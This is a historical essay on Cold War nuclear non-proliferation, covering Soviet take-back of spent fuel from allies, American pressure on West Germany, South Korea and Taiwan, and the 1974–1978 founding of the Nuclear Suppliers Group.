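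In a 1972 agreement, the Soviet Union undertook to collect East Germany's spent fuel within three months after it had cooled for two years. The pools at Greifswald, on the Baltic coast, had room for only two years' fuel. *The Soviet Nuclear Archipelago* recounts that in 1978 Soviet officials suddenly announced that the special rail cars were not available. The East Germans sent a train designed for a smaller power station, but it was damaged in the Soviet Union and took months to come back. By early 1979, the East Germans feared that they would be unable to refuel their two oldest reactors the following year.

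RT-1 was also late. Its first section began regular operation only in 1977, and it worked so slowly that Mayak became reluctant to accept more fuel. Because trains and reprocessing capacity were short, the Soviet energy minister told Central European governments in December 1978 that they would have to keep their used fuel for at least five years. His ministry ordered operators to build stores with room for up to ten years' consumption. On the figures above, this raised a client's normal holding at each reactor from about 28 significant quantities of plutonium to about 69. There is no evidence that any government diverted fuel from these pools.

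### Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Hungary

Czechoslovakia came closest to having a nuclear industry of its own. It mined uranium and manufactured VVER-440 reactors for the rest of the bloc. Its first power reactor, at Bohunice in Slovakia, used heavy water and ran on natural uranium. That design might have reduced the country's need for Soviet enrichment, but the reactor performed badly and closed after a serious accident in 1977. The first VVER on the same site started up the next year. From then on, Czechoslovakia depended on Soviet fuel for its power reactors, even though it could build the reactors itself.

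East Germany had to send its used fuel a long way by rail, across Poland to the Soviet Union. Polish railways took responsibility for the journey, and workers had to change the wheels at the Soviet border because Soviet tracks were wider. A loaded car could weigh 169 tonnes. The East Germans seem to have doubted the safety of the early VVER, which could not cope with a major break in its main cooling pipes. They put the plant on the coast partly for the cooling water and partly to keep it away from large cities.

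Hungary's obligation to return fuel dated from a 1966 nuclear cooperation agreement. Hungarian officials pressed Moscow for a more modern reactor and got an improved VVER-440 with better containment, which the Soviet Union first built at Paks on the Danube and then adopted at home. Allies could therefore sometimes negotiate safer reactors, but the fuel terms did not change.

Moscow's power over these governments was less one-sided than the contracts suggest. Cutting off fuel would have caused blackouts in countries whose factories supplied the Soviet Union, and the trouble at Greifswald showed that Soviet failures could unintentionally threaten an ally's electricity supply. None of the accounts of these three countries describes Moscow withholding fuel to win a dispute. Soviet officials could still have gained influence by threatening to do so, but the files that would show whether they made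 such threats may still be closed.

### Finland's Loviisa plant

Finland was outside the bloc, but its leaders had to be very careful in their relations with Moscow. *The Soviet Nuclear Archipelago* cites the Finnish historian Karl-Erik Michelsen, who judges that the Soviet bid for the Loviisa plant was technically and economically worse than its Western rivals. The Finns accepted it under political pressure, but then bargained so hard over the details that the Soviet side became little more than a subcontractor, delivering the reactor vessel and a few other main parts. The Finnish electricity company redesigned the rest and put the reactors inside Western-style steel containments. According to Time's *Energy*, the Finns called the result "Eastinghouse", after the American manufacturer Westinghouse.

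However, Finland had the same fuel terms as Moscow's allies. Cochran and colleagues count thirteen Finnish shipments of used fuel to Mayak between 1981 and 1994, totaling 280 tonnes. At 9 kilograms of plutonium per tonne, the fuel contained about 2.5 tonnes of plutonium, or some 315 significant quantities. The Soviet Union, and later Russia, kept the plutonium and the waste.

Finland was willing to send its used reactor fuel back to the Soviet Union. In the 1970s it passed a law requiring nuclear waste to leave the country, and its officials argued that a supplier of fresh fuel should take the used fuel back. Returning the fuel relieved buyers of a dangerous and expensive problem that Western suppliers generally left to them. This considerably strengthened the system as a means of control, because a client that wanted to be rid of its used fuel had little reason to cheat.

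### Romania, Egypt, Libya and North Korea

Romania belonged to the Warsaw Pact, but its leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, tried to limit its dependence on Moscow. After long talks, Romania chose Canadian reactors, which use natural uranium and heavy water. It would not need Soviet enrichment, and the used fuel would stay in Romania under IAEA inspection. The first reactor did not start until 1996, well after Ceaușescu's fall, so the plan gave him no plutonium. But in 1992 the new government told the IAEA that his scientists had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985, at a research centre with an American-supplied reactor. This was only one eighty-thousandth of a significant quantity, but the Soviet system was meant to keep allies from doing such work, and Romania had gone further outside that system than any other ally.

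Egypt's Soviet-supplied research reactor started up in 1961. Its thermal power was 2 megawatts, so it could make well under a kilogram of plutonium a year. According to several accounts, President Gamal Abdel Nasser asked Moscow for nuclear weapons in the 1960s and Moscow refused. Egypt never got a Soviet power reactor. It turned towards Washington in the 1970s, but American plans to sell it a power reactor fell through after Congress tightened the export rules.

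Moscow went further with Libya, agreeing in 1975 to supply a research centre with a reactor and to train Libyan technicians. From 1977 newspapers reported that it would also sell Libya a power station, but Libyan officials were still negotiating for one in October 1984. Libya had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it accepted full-scope safeguards in 1980, later than the treaty required. The research reactor exposed a weakness in the fuel rules, because it used uranium enriched to 80 percent, which needed no reprocessing or further enrichment for use in a weapon. In 2004, after Libya had given up a weapons programme that relied on equipment from a Pakistani smuggling network, an aircraft took about 16 kilograms of unused reactor fuel back to Russia. This fuel contained roughly half a significant quantity of uranium-235.

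It is uncertain whether Libya would have had to return fuel from the planned power station. Gloria Duffy, an American analyst of Soviet nuclear exports, reported that it would, but Potter found no other source for this. In private talks, Soviet officials told the Americans that taking back fuel was their general policy, but they would not confirm that it applied to Cuba, where they were also building reactors. American officials kept asking, which suggests they considered the matter open.

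Soviet control failed most clearly in North Korea. The country had a Soviet research reactor from the 1960s, and in the early 1980s it began building a larger reactor of its own. This one used graphite and natural uranium from North Korean mines, so it did not depend on Soviet enrichment. In December 1985 North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in connection with a Soviet promise of four VVER-440 power reactors. Moscow had used the offer to bring a client formally under the treaty, but it never delivered the reactors, and North Korea did not accept full-scope safeguards until 1992. By then North Korea had run its own reactor for several years and built a plant beside it to extract plutonium from the spent fuel. It tested a bomb made from this plutonium in 2006.

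If the four VVERs had gone ahead, take-back would have applied to their fuel but not to the home-built reactor's, because a supplier controls only the material it supplies. For other material, Moscow depended on inspectors, or on the client wanting electricity from Soviet reactors more than a bomb.

### Why Moscow wanted the fuel back

Potter accepts that narrow self-interest explains much of Soviet policy, since Moscow wanted above all to keep nuclear weapons from its traditional enemies. But he argues that the range and consistency of its efforts show that Soviet leaders also understood the general danger of proliferation. Another analyst, Toby Trister Gati, thought that Soviet practice fell short of Soviet speeches, but Potter says his study does not support this view. Duffy suggests that exports were lax in the 1950s because Khrushchev knowingly accepted some nuclear risk in return for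 political gains.

Political control clearly mattered to Moscow. *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace* quotes the historian Sonja Schmid, who writes that Soviet leaders feared Western reactors would loosen their economic hold on Eastern Europe and then threaten the bloc's unity. That fear explains why Moscow wanted to sell reactors and fresh fuel. It does not explain well why Moscow took back spent fuel, because a client depends on its next load of fuel whether or not it returns the last one.

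The Soviet nuclear industry also had a use for the returned spent fuel. Yefim Slavsky, who ran the ministry responsible, pushed for RT-1 partly because he expected to need a lot of plutonium for breeder reactors, which produce more of it than they consume. The recovered uranium went into fuel for RBMK reactors. But breeders remained a small part of the Soviet programme, and officials who urgently wanted plutonium would probably not have told their allies to keep the spent fuel for five years.

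It is harder to judge whether the Soviet Union profited from supplying its allies. Davey thought control over fuel supplies was profitable. Each new reactor also reduced an ally's demand for Soviet oil, which was sold to allies well below the world price, but Bulgaria paid nothing for reprocessing. The best nuclear business was with the West. By 1979, when RAND published Duffy's *Soviet nuclear energy*, the Soviet Union was the largest supplier of enrichment to Western Europe. These customers sent their own uranium and paid to have it enriched as an ordinary commercial service.

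Non-proliferation best explains why Moscow both refused to sell reprocessing plants and took back plutonium from an ally and a neutral neighbour, in Bulgaria's case without charge. Moscow gave up little by this restraint, however, because the same contracts also tied clients to it and promised fuel for Soviet reactors. Its policy in Eastern Europe is therefore weak evidence of what Soviet leaders would have sacrificed to stop the spread of weapons.

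Argentina is a better test because the motives conflicted there. It had not joined the treaty and refused full-scope safeguards. On 10 March 1980, an American law cut off nuclear exports to countries in that position. By mid-April, the Soviet news agency had reported a first step towards nuclear cooperation with Argentina, which had become an important source of grain for the Soviet Union. Moscow later supplied enrichment and heavy water under safeguards that covered only these items, not the whole Argentine programme. It had already sold heavy water to India on similar terms. Potter notes that Soviet writers on proliferation hardly mentioned Argentina but criticised Brazil, whose supplier was West Germany.

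American pressure on a hold-out had given Moscow a customer, as American officials had feared since the 1950s. The Soviet Union was reliably restrained with clients that had no other supplier, but much less so when a sale could win a new partner.

### Take-back after 1991 and at Bushehr

Parts of the take-back system outlived the Soviet Union. A 1991 Russian environmental law banned the import of radioactive material for storage or burial. Chuen's *Russian Spent Nuclear Fuel* explains that imports for reprocessing remained legal, but a 1995 decree required Russia to return the resulting waste to the customer unless an older contract said otherwise. Most of the older contracts expired in the mid-1990s. Finland kept sending fuel under its old contract, however, and in January 1995 Hungary sent about 110 tonnes under a new one. *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace* therefore oversimplifies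 when it describes a temporary reversal of take-back during Russia's democratic years.

But the terms had changed, and Russia now received $10 million for each Hungarian shipment, according to Cochran and colleagues. In 1994, Hungary's four Paks reactors discharged fuel containing about 549 kilograms of plutonium, nearly 70 significant quantities. A protocol quoted by Bellona (2013), a Norwegian environmental group, obliged Russia to accept all the Russian-made fuel from Paks after at least five years' cooling. But by 2002 Russia had stopped taking the fuel, in breach of its contract, Nikiforov (2002) reported. Clients were also losing interest. Finland banned the export of nuclear waste in 1994, with a short exception for Loviisa, and in January 2000 the Slovak economy ministry halted a shipment of about 300 tonnes because it considered the deal bad for the country (Kudrik, 2000). Several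 governments built their own stores, and plutonium that Moscow had once insisted on removing began to stay in the client countries.

In July 2001 President Vladimir Putin signed laws that allowed Russia to import foreign spent fuel again. Bunn's *Russian Import of Foreign Spent Fuel* reports that the atomic energy ministry hoped to bring in 20,000 tonnes over ten years and earn $21 billion, although polls found 90 percent of Russians opposed. To reach that target, the ministry needed fuel of American origin, which its owners could send to Russia only if Washington agreed. In October 2002 the American official John Bolton offered to consider such transfers favourably if Russia ended its sensitive nuclear cooperation with Iran.

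The main project in that cooperation was the power station at Bushehr, on the Persian Gulf. A West German company had begun building it before the 1979 revolution, and in January 1995 Russia contracted to complete it with a VVER-1000, a larger version of the VVER-440. A reactor of this size discharges about 20 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing about 180 kilograms of plutonium, or more than 22 significant quantities. The United States wanted Russia to abandon the project. Russia instead returned to the Soviet practice of taking back used fuel, and signed an agreement with Iran to do so in February 2005. It began delivering fresh fuel in December 2007.

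By then President George W. Bush supported Russia's fuel deliveries to the Bushehr reactor, arguing that they left Iran no need to learn how to enrich uranium. Soviet clients in Eastern Europe had relied on supplied fuel for decades, but Iran already had an enrichment plant at Natanz, which an opposition group had revealed in 2002. The Bushehr agreement dealt with the plutonium in the reactor's fuel but gave Russia no control over uranium that Iran enriched itself.

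## American pressure on West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan

The Soviet Union's leverage over its clients came largely from supplying their reactor fuel. The United States could also withhold fuel and credit, but it had stronger leverage over West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan because it was their main protection against invasion. None of the three has nuclear weapons today. West Germany gave up only the option of building them, while South Korea and Taiwan gave up weapons programmes, which Taiwan did not finally do until 1988.

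### West Germany, 1967–1975

By the usual definitions, West Germany never pursued a bomb. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) lists it among 28 countries that built or inherited power reactors without seeking nuclear weapons. But its leaders wanted to keep the option open. In 1957 and 1958 its defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, negotiated with France and Italy on joint nuclear work, which de Gaulle ended after he returned to power. In a memorandum of May 1957, the CIA judged that if France began making weapons alone, it was "almost certain that West Germany would follow suit", but France built weapons and West Germany did not. The memorandum is quoted in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*.

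West Germany strongly resisted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In early 1967 Konrad Adenauer, the country's first chancellor, called it the Morgenthau Plan squared, after an American wartime scheme to strip Germany of its industry. Kurt Georg Kiesinger, the chancellor at the time, complained of "atomic complicity" between the superpowers. His party worried about the treaty's wording on inspections and on a future European force, and about Moscow's claim that it still had a right to intervene in West Germany under clauses of the United Nations Charter about wartime enemies. Kiesinger's foreign minister, the Social Democrat Willy Brandt, favoured the treaty. Their coalition could not agree and left the decision until after the election of September 1969.

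The United States kept more than 200,000 soldiers in West Germany, and the West German government had reason to fear losing some of them. From 1966, a group of senators led by Mike Mansfield called for large troop cuts. Chancellor Ludwig Erhard's government fell that autumn, partly because the United States demanded that West Germany help pay for the troops. The political scientist Gene Gerzhoy argued in 2015 that West German leaders never really trusted the American guarantee and would have preferred their own bomb. In his view, they gave up that option because the United States threatened to abandon them if they did not.

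This may explain why Bonn never started a programme, but it does not fit the timing of the signature very well. In February 1969 President Nixon ordered his officials not to press other countries, and West Germany in particular, to join the treaty. West Germany signed on 28 November that year, when American pressure was weaker than it had been for years. The change of government seems to have mattered more. Brandt, who became chancellor in October, wanted better relations with the Soviet Union, Poland and East Germany, and could hardly have expected them while he kept a nuclear option open. On signing, his government declared its understanding that NATO would continue to ensure the country's security.

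Ratification took another five and a half years. The government waited for Euratom to reach its agreement with the IAEA in 1973, and many Christian Democrats still opposed the treaty when parliament approved it in 1974. West Germany completed ratification on 2 May 1975, three days before the first review conference opened. Eight weeks later it signed a contract to sell Brazil a complete set of nuclear plants, including plants for enrichment and reprocessing.

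### South Korea, 1975–1976

South Korea's programme grew out of doubts about American protection. In 1969 Nixon announced that Asian allies should provide most of the soldiers for their own defence, and by 1971 he had withdrawn one of the two American divisions in Korea, about 20,000 men. President Park Chung Hee began a secret nuclear weapons effort around that time. The communist victory in South Vietnam in April 1975 gave him another reason to doubt American promises. Security guarantees have usually kept allies from seeking the bomb, according to *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (2017), a dissertation based on declassified American files, but South Korea, Taiwan and Japan all went some way towards nuclear weapons despite having such guarantees.

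Park needed a reprocessing plant to obtain plutonium, and in 1975 a French company agreed to supply a small one. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty that April. The treaty allowed reprocessing under inspection, so American officials could not accuse South Korea of breaking it. They objected because, with a stock of separated plutonium, South Korea could have finished bomb parts within weeks.

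In the summer of 1975 the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, began asking Seoul to cancel its planned reprocessing plant. The Koreans refused and offered extra inspections instead. Washington then tied the plant to the financing of South Korea's second power reactor, which needed loans from the US Export-Import Bank. In December Sneider warned that the whole partnership, including military cooperation, was at risk. Canada, which was negotiating to sell South Korea another reactor, threatened to stop the sale unless Seoul gave up reprocessing.

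South Korea cancelled the French plant in January 1976. In May the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, told his Korean counterpart that Washington would review the entire relationship if Seoul still pursued nuclear weapons. The CIA later concluded that Park suspended the weapons project in December. American officials had made so many threats at once that it is hard to tell which moved him. Miller quotes the scholar Daniel Drezner's view that a nuclear cut-off would have "completely devastated" South Korea's plans for energy independence, but also considers the threats to the alliance and foreign aid key.

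### Taiwan, 1976–1988

Taiwan began planning a bomb soon after China's test in 1964. Taiwan's military research institute first proposed buying a reactor and a reprocessing plant together. When a leading scientist objected to the cost, the government obtained much of the same equipment through a civilian institute. Canada sold Taiwan a 40-megawatt research reactor, which started up in 1973 and was similar to the one India used to make the plutonium for its 1974 explosion. The reactor ran on natural uranium and could produce roughly 10 kilograms of plutonium a year, a little more than one significant quantity. Taiwan had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty but lost its IAEA membership in 1971, after the United Nations gave China's seat to Beijing. IAEA inspectors continued to visit under an arrangement that involved the United States.

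In 1976 American officials became alarmed by signs that Taiwan was working on reprocessing. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised in September that Taiwan would neither reprocess fuel nor build nuclear weapons. In early 1977 Washington nevertheless sent experts to inspect the facilities, then demanded that Taiwan dismantle its reprocessing laboratory and stop the reactor until the two governments had agreed on safer arrangements. Taiwan imported over 80 percent of its energy, mostly as oil, and was building nuclear power stations to reduce this dependence. According to a study that Miller cites, most of the Taiwanese officials who met to discuss the demands argued for accepting them. They pointed out that nuclear power would soon supply half of the island's electricity and that the United States controlled the fuel.

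Taiwan complied, but Washington let the research reactor restart, and in the 1980s the institute secretly resumed work towards separating plutonium. Miller dates the end of both the Taiwanese and the South Korean programmes to the late 1970s, which is therefore too early for Taiwan. The institute's deputy director, Chang Hsien-yi, was reporting to the CIA, and in January 1988 he left for the United States. Chiang, by then president, died the same month. The Reagan administration demanded that Taiwan close the reactor permanently and abandon reprocessing, and the new president, Lee Teng-hui, agreed. The United States had also been shipping the reactor's used fuel to South Carolina since the mid-1980s, much as the Soviet Union took back fuel from its own clients.

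The threats of 1977 stopped the work that inspectors could see, but did not change the government's mind for long. Washington needed an informant inside the programme before it could act a second time.

### Why the allies believed the threats

Allies had reason to doubt an American threat to abandon them. If the United States had withdrawn its troops from South Korea over a reprocessing plant, it might have invited the war they were there to prevent. Smaller threats were easier to believe. Refusing a loan or a shipment of fuel would lose Washington an export order and some goodwill, but could leave South Korea or Taiwan short of electricity. Dependence made the threats credible mainly because carrying them out would hurt the United States less than the ally. American officials could start with these smaller penalties without explicitly threatening the alliance.

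Congress made the threats more credible by taking some of the decision away from the president. In June 1976 it passed the Symington Amendment, which cut off most economic and military aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing equipment without accepting strict conditions. Allies could no longer assume that a friendly administration would overlook a violation. However, the law let the president waive the penalty, and Washington had by then stopped pressing Israel and was later lenient towards Pakistan. South Korea had cancelled the French plant five months before the law passed, so direct pressure from the administration must have been enough in that case. Bell et al. (2023) argue more generally that American policy worked because the United States had the power to change other states' incentives and enough agreement at home to make its commitments last.

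### Why the allies also needed assurance

Threatening to abandon an ally can backfire, because an ally that fears abandonment has good reason to want its own bomb. A government gives in to a threat only if it expects to escape punishment by doing so, but the steps that make a threat more believable often make the promise to withhold punishment less believable. Pauly (2025) calls this the "assurance dilemma" in *The Art of Coercion*. He studies South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, none of which was an American ally. The dilemma is probably worse when the target is an ally, because the protection that Washington threatens to withdraw is also the reward for giving up the bomb.

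West Germany got the most convincing assurance. It had a permanent seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, and American troops and warheads stayed on its territory. South Korea's assurance was less certain. In 1977, a year after Seoul cancelled the French plant, President Jimmy Carter announced he would withdraw the remaining American ground troops. Korean politicians began to talk openly about nuclear weapons again. Carter suspended the withdrawal in 1979, and in 1981 President Reagan promised to keep the troops in place. Chun Doo-hwan, the general who had taken power after Park's assassination in 1979, then cut back what remained of the weapons research.

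Taiwan complied with American demands in 1977 but still lost its security guarantee. The United States recognised the government in Beijing on 1 January 1979, withdrew its last troops from Taiwan during that year and ended the defence treaty at the end of the year. Congress provided for continued arms sales but made no firm promise to defend Taiwan. Losing the guarantee would help explain why Taiwan's scientists resumed their work in the 1980s, when South Korea's did not do so on a similar scale. Julia Macdonald, one of the reviewers in Saunders and colleagues, suggests that even earlier the Taiwanese may have believed the American threats and carried on because they expected to be abandoned whatever they did. She also thinks they may simply have hoped to keep the programme secret. Miller's account relies mainly on American documents, which cannot show which explanation is right.

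The historian Hal Brands asks, in Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, how much of West Germany's and South Korea's restraint came from the American guarantee and how much from the troops behind it. It is hard to separate the two effects using these cases, because West Germany and South Korea kept both the guarantee and the troops, while Taiwan lost both. The cases do suggest that a guarantee discourages proliferation only while the ally expects it to last.

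### Miller's findings on sanctions

South Korea and Taiwan are unusual because American sanctions rarely stop a weapons programme that has already begun. In *Stopping the Bomb*, Miller found that sanctions succeeded in three of the 22 cases, or about 14 percent, in which the United States imposed them on an existing programme.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this figure leaves out most of the effect. He combined a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000 with a new list of American sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He measured dependence on the United States by factors such as trade, aid and American troops, and treated the threat of sanctions as credible from the late 1970s, once Congress had written it into law. After that, states that depended heavily on the United States were less likely to start weapons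 programmes, and the states that did start them mostly had little to lose from sanctions.

A made-up example shows how this distorts the success rate. Suppose that twenty governments want a bomb and fourteen of them depend on Washington. Twelve of the fourteen foresee the penalties and never begin. The other two misjudge the risk, begin, and stop when sanctions are imposed. The six independent governments all begin and ignore the sanctions. Counting only the cases where sanctions were imposed gives two successes in eight, or 25 percent. But the threat and the sanctions together would have stopped fourteen of the twenty, or 70 percent.

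A list of sanctions would leave out American successes such as Sweden, where Washington never needed to impose any. In the 1950s Sweden planned to make bomb plutonium in its power reactors. By 1963 its nuclear officials had concluded that reactors running on American enriched uranium would be cheaper, and Washington kept the fuel's price low partly to encourage that choice. Sweden had to accept American inspections to get the fuel, which made the weapons plan much harder to carry out.

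According to Miller, South Korea and Taiwan did not expect sanctions when they began their nuclear weapons programmes, and learned only later how much they stood to lose. Their reactors made them easier to watch and to punish. Miller found that among states seeking weapons between 1945 and 2000, those that had power reactors or were building them faced American sanctions in 29 percent of years, compared with 8.9 percent for the rest. In sixty declassified intelligence assessments, American analysts underestimated the programmes of states with power reactors 14.8 percent of the time, and those of states without them 51.5 percent of the time.

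The timing broadly supports Miller. Nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*. But other things changed in the same years. Matthew Fuhrmann, another reviewer in Saunders and colleagues, notes that Miller controlled for membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and still found the effect. However, the treaty may also have influenced countries that had not joined, and it came into force only six years before the American law, so statistical analysis can hardly separate their effects. Many of the states most interested in a bomb had also started programmes by 1976, so fewer new ones would have followed in any case.

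In the same reviews, Jayita Sarkar objects that the United States was losing economic power in the 1970s and often failed to control what its allies exported. Her objection is strong for West Germany and France as suppliers, but weaker for South Korea and Taiwan, which still needed American fuel, money and soldiers. Miller calls these easy cases for his argument, since friendly states are more likely to give way.

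### Moscow's part

The Soviet Union played a large part in the West German case. It had demanded a nonproliferation treaty mainly to restrain Bonn, and it could offer Brandt the better relations he wanted. In August 1970, nine months after he signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the two governments signed a treaty renouncing force and accepting the existing borders in Europe. Leopoldo Nuti, in Maddux and Macdonald, thinks historians should give more weight to Soviet concern about West Germany when explaining why the superpowers cooperated. Washington and Moscow were clearly working toward the same goal, but none of these studies describes a joint approach to get Brandt's signature.

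In South Korea and Taiwan, the United States acted without Soviet help, and its most useful partner was Canada. It had little reason to fear that Moscow would ally with either state. The Soviet Union had armed South Korea's enemy, North Korea. Taiwan was less certain, because it and Moscow were both hostile to Beijing. In 1968 Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with ties to the KGB, visited Taipei and met Chiang Ching-kuo, but no alliance followed. Soviet leaders therefore gave up little by leaving the two nuclear programmes to the Americans.

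Soviet restraint towards North Korea may have mattered more. American officials worried that if South Korea got the bomb, the Soviet Union or China might give nuclear weapons to the North. Andrew Coe, in Saunders and colleagues, criticises Miller for neglecting this side of the problem. He argues that if Washington had let its allies build bombs, Moscow would have let its own allies do the same, so both powers gained from holding everyone back. Park would have been harder to persuade if the Soviet Union had already given North Korea a bomb.

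## The Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1974–1978

The United States had stopped France's sale of a reprocessing plant to South Korea by threatening South Korea. A more general solution was for exporting countries to agree on what they would sell and on what conditions. From 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union helped build such an agreement in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The two countries had also worked together on the rules of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but now the main resistance came from France and West Germany. On the most disputed question, the Soviet position was closer to the original American position than the French or West German position was.

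### What India's test exposed

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. A month later Secretary of State Henry Kissinger admitted that American safeguards had been "lousy". His admission appears in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), the fullest collection of American records on the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

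India had not joined the treaty, and the treaty's export rules were limited. Article III requires safeguards on the nuclear material and specialised equipment that members sell to non-nuclear-weapon states. It allows the sale of an enrichment or reprocessing plant under inspection, and it does not cover technology, such as the designs and operating knowledge a buyer would need to build a second plant. France, a major exporter, had not signed and was not bound even by these rules.

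The Zangger Committee, named after the Swiss professor who chaired it, had been working out which equipment counted as "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use under Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It produced a trigger list of exports that required safeguards, but the list did not include technology. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based on British archives, reports that Charles Van Doren, an American arms control official, told the British that France would not accept the committee's work because of its link to the treaty.

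The idea of a wider group was slightly older than India's test. In March 1974 an American interagency report proposed talks among suppliers of enrichment and reprocessing technology. It warned that other exporters might ignore the Zangger list if they expected France to undercut them by selling without safeguards. After India's test, senior officials gave the proposal the attention it had lacked.

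### The approach to Moscow

Kissinger decided to go ahead at a staff meeting on 2 August 1974. He had been dismissive of the treaty under Nixon, and he still did not want the United States to "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote". He argued that any new nuclear state would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened America. War on the Rocks reports that he also worried about looking like "everyone's maiden aunt", and that his staff suggested bringing in the Soviets. His advisers offered him a choice between a large public conference and a discreet meeting of the most advanced suppliers, and he chose the latter.

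The Soviet Union was not yet a major exporter, but it had sponsored the treaty and could become one. Kissinger and Gromyko exchanged notes in August and September, and the American ambassador, Walter Stoessel, then held talks in Moscow. *Nuclear Export Controls and Non-Proliferation*, an American issues paper in the Ford Library, records that the Soviets were willing to discuss enrichment and reprocessing technology, and special limits on sales to areas such as the Middle East. Gromyko hinted in his note that he might prefer an arrangement between the two powers alone. Stoessel replied that other suppliers could bypass such an arrangement. Igor Morokhov, a senior Soviet atomic energy official, eventually said he personally favoured a conference, and by December his government had agreed to attend.

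Ten years earlier, Dobrynin had refused even to talk privately about China's bomb. The request to join the suppliers group was much easier for Moscow to accept, because the proposed rules were close to existing Soviet practice and did not single out an ally. But the Soviet Union would be the only communist member among American allies. Kissinger's advisers thought they could make this more acceptable by presenting the first members as the core of a larger group that Soviet allies could join.

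The Americans circulated five proposals. Suppliers would require buyers to promise peaceful use, accept IAEA safeguards, and protect their plants and materials against theft. They would use "special restraint" in selling weapons-grade material and enrichment or reprocessing technology. They might also set strict conditions for sales to unstable regions.

### The price of French membership

By late December 1974, Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had agreed to attend, but Japan had not answered. West Germany would attend only if all the key suppliers did, which meant that France had to attend too. This gave France considerable influence over the terms.

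French officials feared that the other suppliers would isolate them, or that poorer countries would accuse them of joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves. But France had reasons to take part. It did not want more nuclear powers in Western Europe, it had invested in enrichment plants of its own, and it bought highly enriched uranium from the United States. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing was also more worried about proliferation than American officials realised. President Gerald Ford asked him in December to let France join the talks.

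In April 1975 the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, asked for assurances that the group would decide by consensus, that its decisions would not apply to contracts already signed, and that its meetings would be confidential. Kissinger accepted all three conditions on 18 April. French officials had observed that the result would be "the least common denominator", and the American official George Vest had replied that this was the nature of such activities.

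The seven governments met in London a few days later. *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal of the National Security Council* gives the date as 23 April, while the National Security Archive gives it as 25 April. The governments broadly agreed that buyers should renounce nuclear explosives, accept safeguards on what they bought, guard it properly, and pass it on only under the same conditions. The serious disagreement was over enrichment and reprocessing. Elliott and Lodal told Kissinger that West Germany generally supported France, and that the others, whatever their own views, would not accept stricter conditions than France would.

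After further meetings in June and September, the negotiators settled the guidelines on 5 November 1975. The French government approved them later that month.

### The guidelines and the trigger list

The guidelines were common policies that each government promised to apply by itself, not a treaty. They covered only sales to non-nuclear-weapon states, so the five nuclear-weapon states could go on trading with one another outside the new rules. Stewart found that Britain entered the talks determined to protect its own status as a nuclear-weapon state, and thinks the other nuclear-weapon states there probably did too.

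The consensus rule weakened several of the American proposals, as the table shows, but it did not weaken all of them.

| Subject | What Washington proposed in 1974–75 | What the guidelines say |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards when selling enrichment or reprocessing technology | On all the buyer's nuclear activities | On the plant supplied and on copies of it |
| Ownership of such plants | Shared with other countries, including the supplier | Suppliers should "encourage" this |
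| Enrichment level | No weapons-grade uranium without the supplier's consent | Nothing above 20 percent without the supplier's consent |
| Unstable regions | Stringent conditions | Consultation on sensitive cases |

The trigger list published in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978) covers reactors, reprocessing plants, fuel factories, enrichment equipment and heavy-water plants, together with their main parts. It also covers nuclear material and purified graphite. Small amounts are exempt. For example, a supplier could send a country up to 500 kilograms of natural uranium a year without safeguards, which contains about 3.5 kilograms of uranium-235, well below a significant quantity.

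The guidelines' main advance over the Zangger list was their treatment of technology. They called on the supplier of a reprocessing plant to make the buyer agree in advance that any plant of the same type opening within a set period of at least twenty years would count as a copy and be subject to IAEA inspection, without proof of where the design came from. If a country bought a plant that opened in 1980 and then opened another using the same chemical process in 1995, it would have to accept inspection of the second plant even if it claimed that its own engineers had designed it.

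The 20 percent limit on enrichment was less protective than it looks, because a plant that reaches 20 percent has already removed about 135 of the 139 atoms of uranium-238 that accompany each atom of uranium-235 in natural uranium. A buyer could therefore respect the limit for years and still be close to making bomb material.

Another provision was meant to stop one supplier from profiting when another put pressure on a client. If a buyer appeared to have broken its promises, the suppliers were to consult at once, and meanwhile none was to act in a way that could undermine measures the others might take. They could then agree to end nuclear supplies. The provision put into writing the restraint that suppliers must show for pressure on a hold-out to work, but they faced no penalty for ignoring it.

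Vest told Kissinger in January 1976 that the guidelines closed many loopholes in earlier supply agreements but would not prevent "indigenous" programmes. The guidelines also left out dual-use equipment, which has both industrial and nuclear uses. British officials called such items "grey areas" and worried that strict controls would hurt unrelated exports.

Western governments and the Soviet Union could write general rules together more easily than they could work on a problem involving a particular country. Pakistan, for example, bought enrichment equipment in separate pieces, including inverters, which supply the high-frequency current that centrifuge motors need. Stewart reports that Britain had some information about these purchases as early as 1976. In 1978 Britain put inverters under export control and asked other manufacturing countries to do the same, but it did not ask the Soviet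 Union. British officials acknowledged that Moscow was generally tough on proliferation, but they feared it might exploit the dispute to draw Pakistan closer. The United States was similarly reluctant to invite Brazil into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, partly because it did not want to expose its dealings with Brazil to Moscow.

### The dispute over full-scope safeguards

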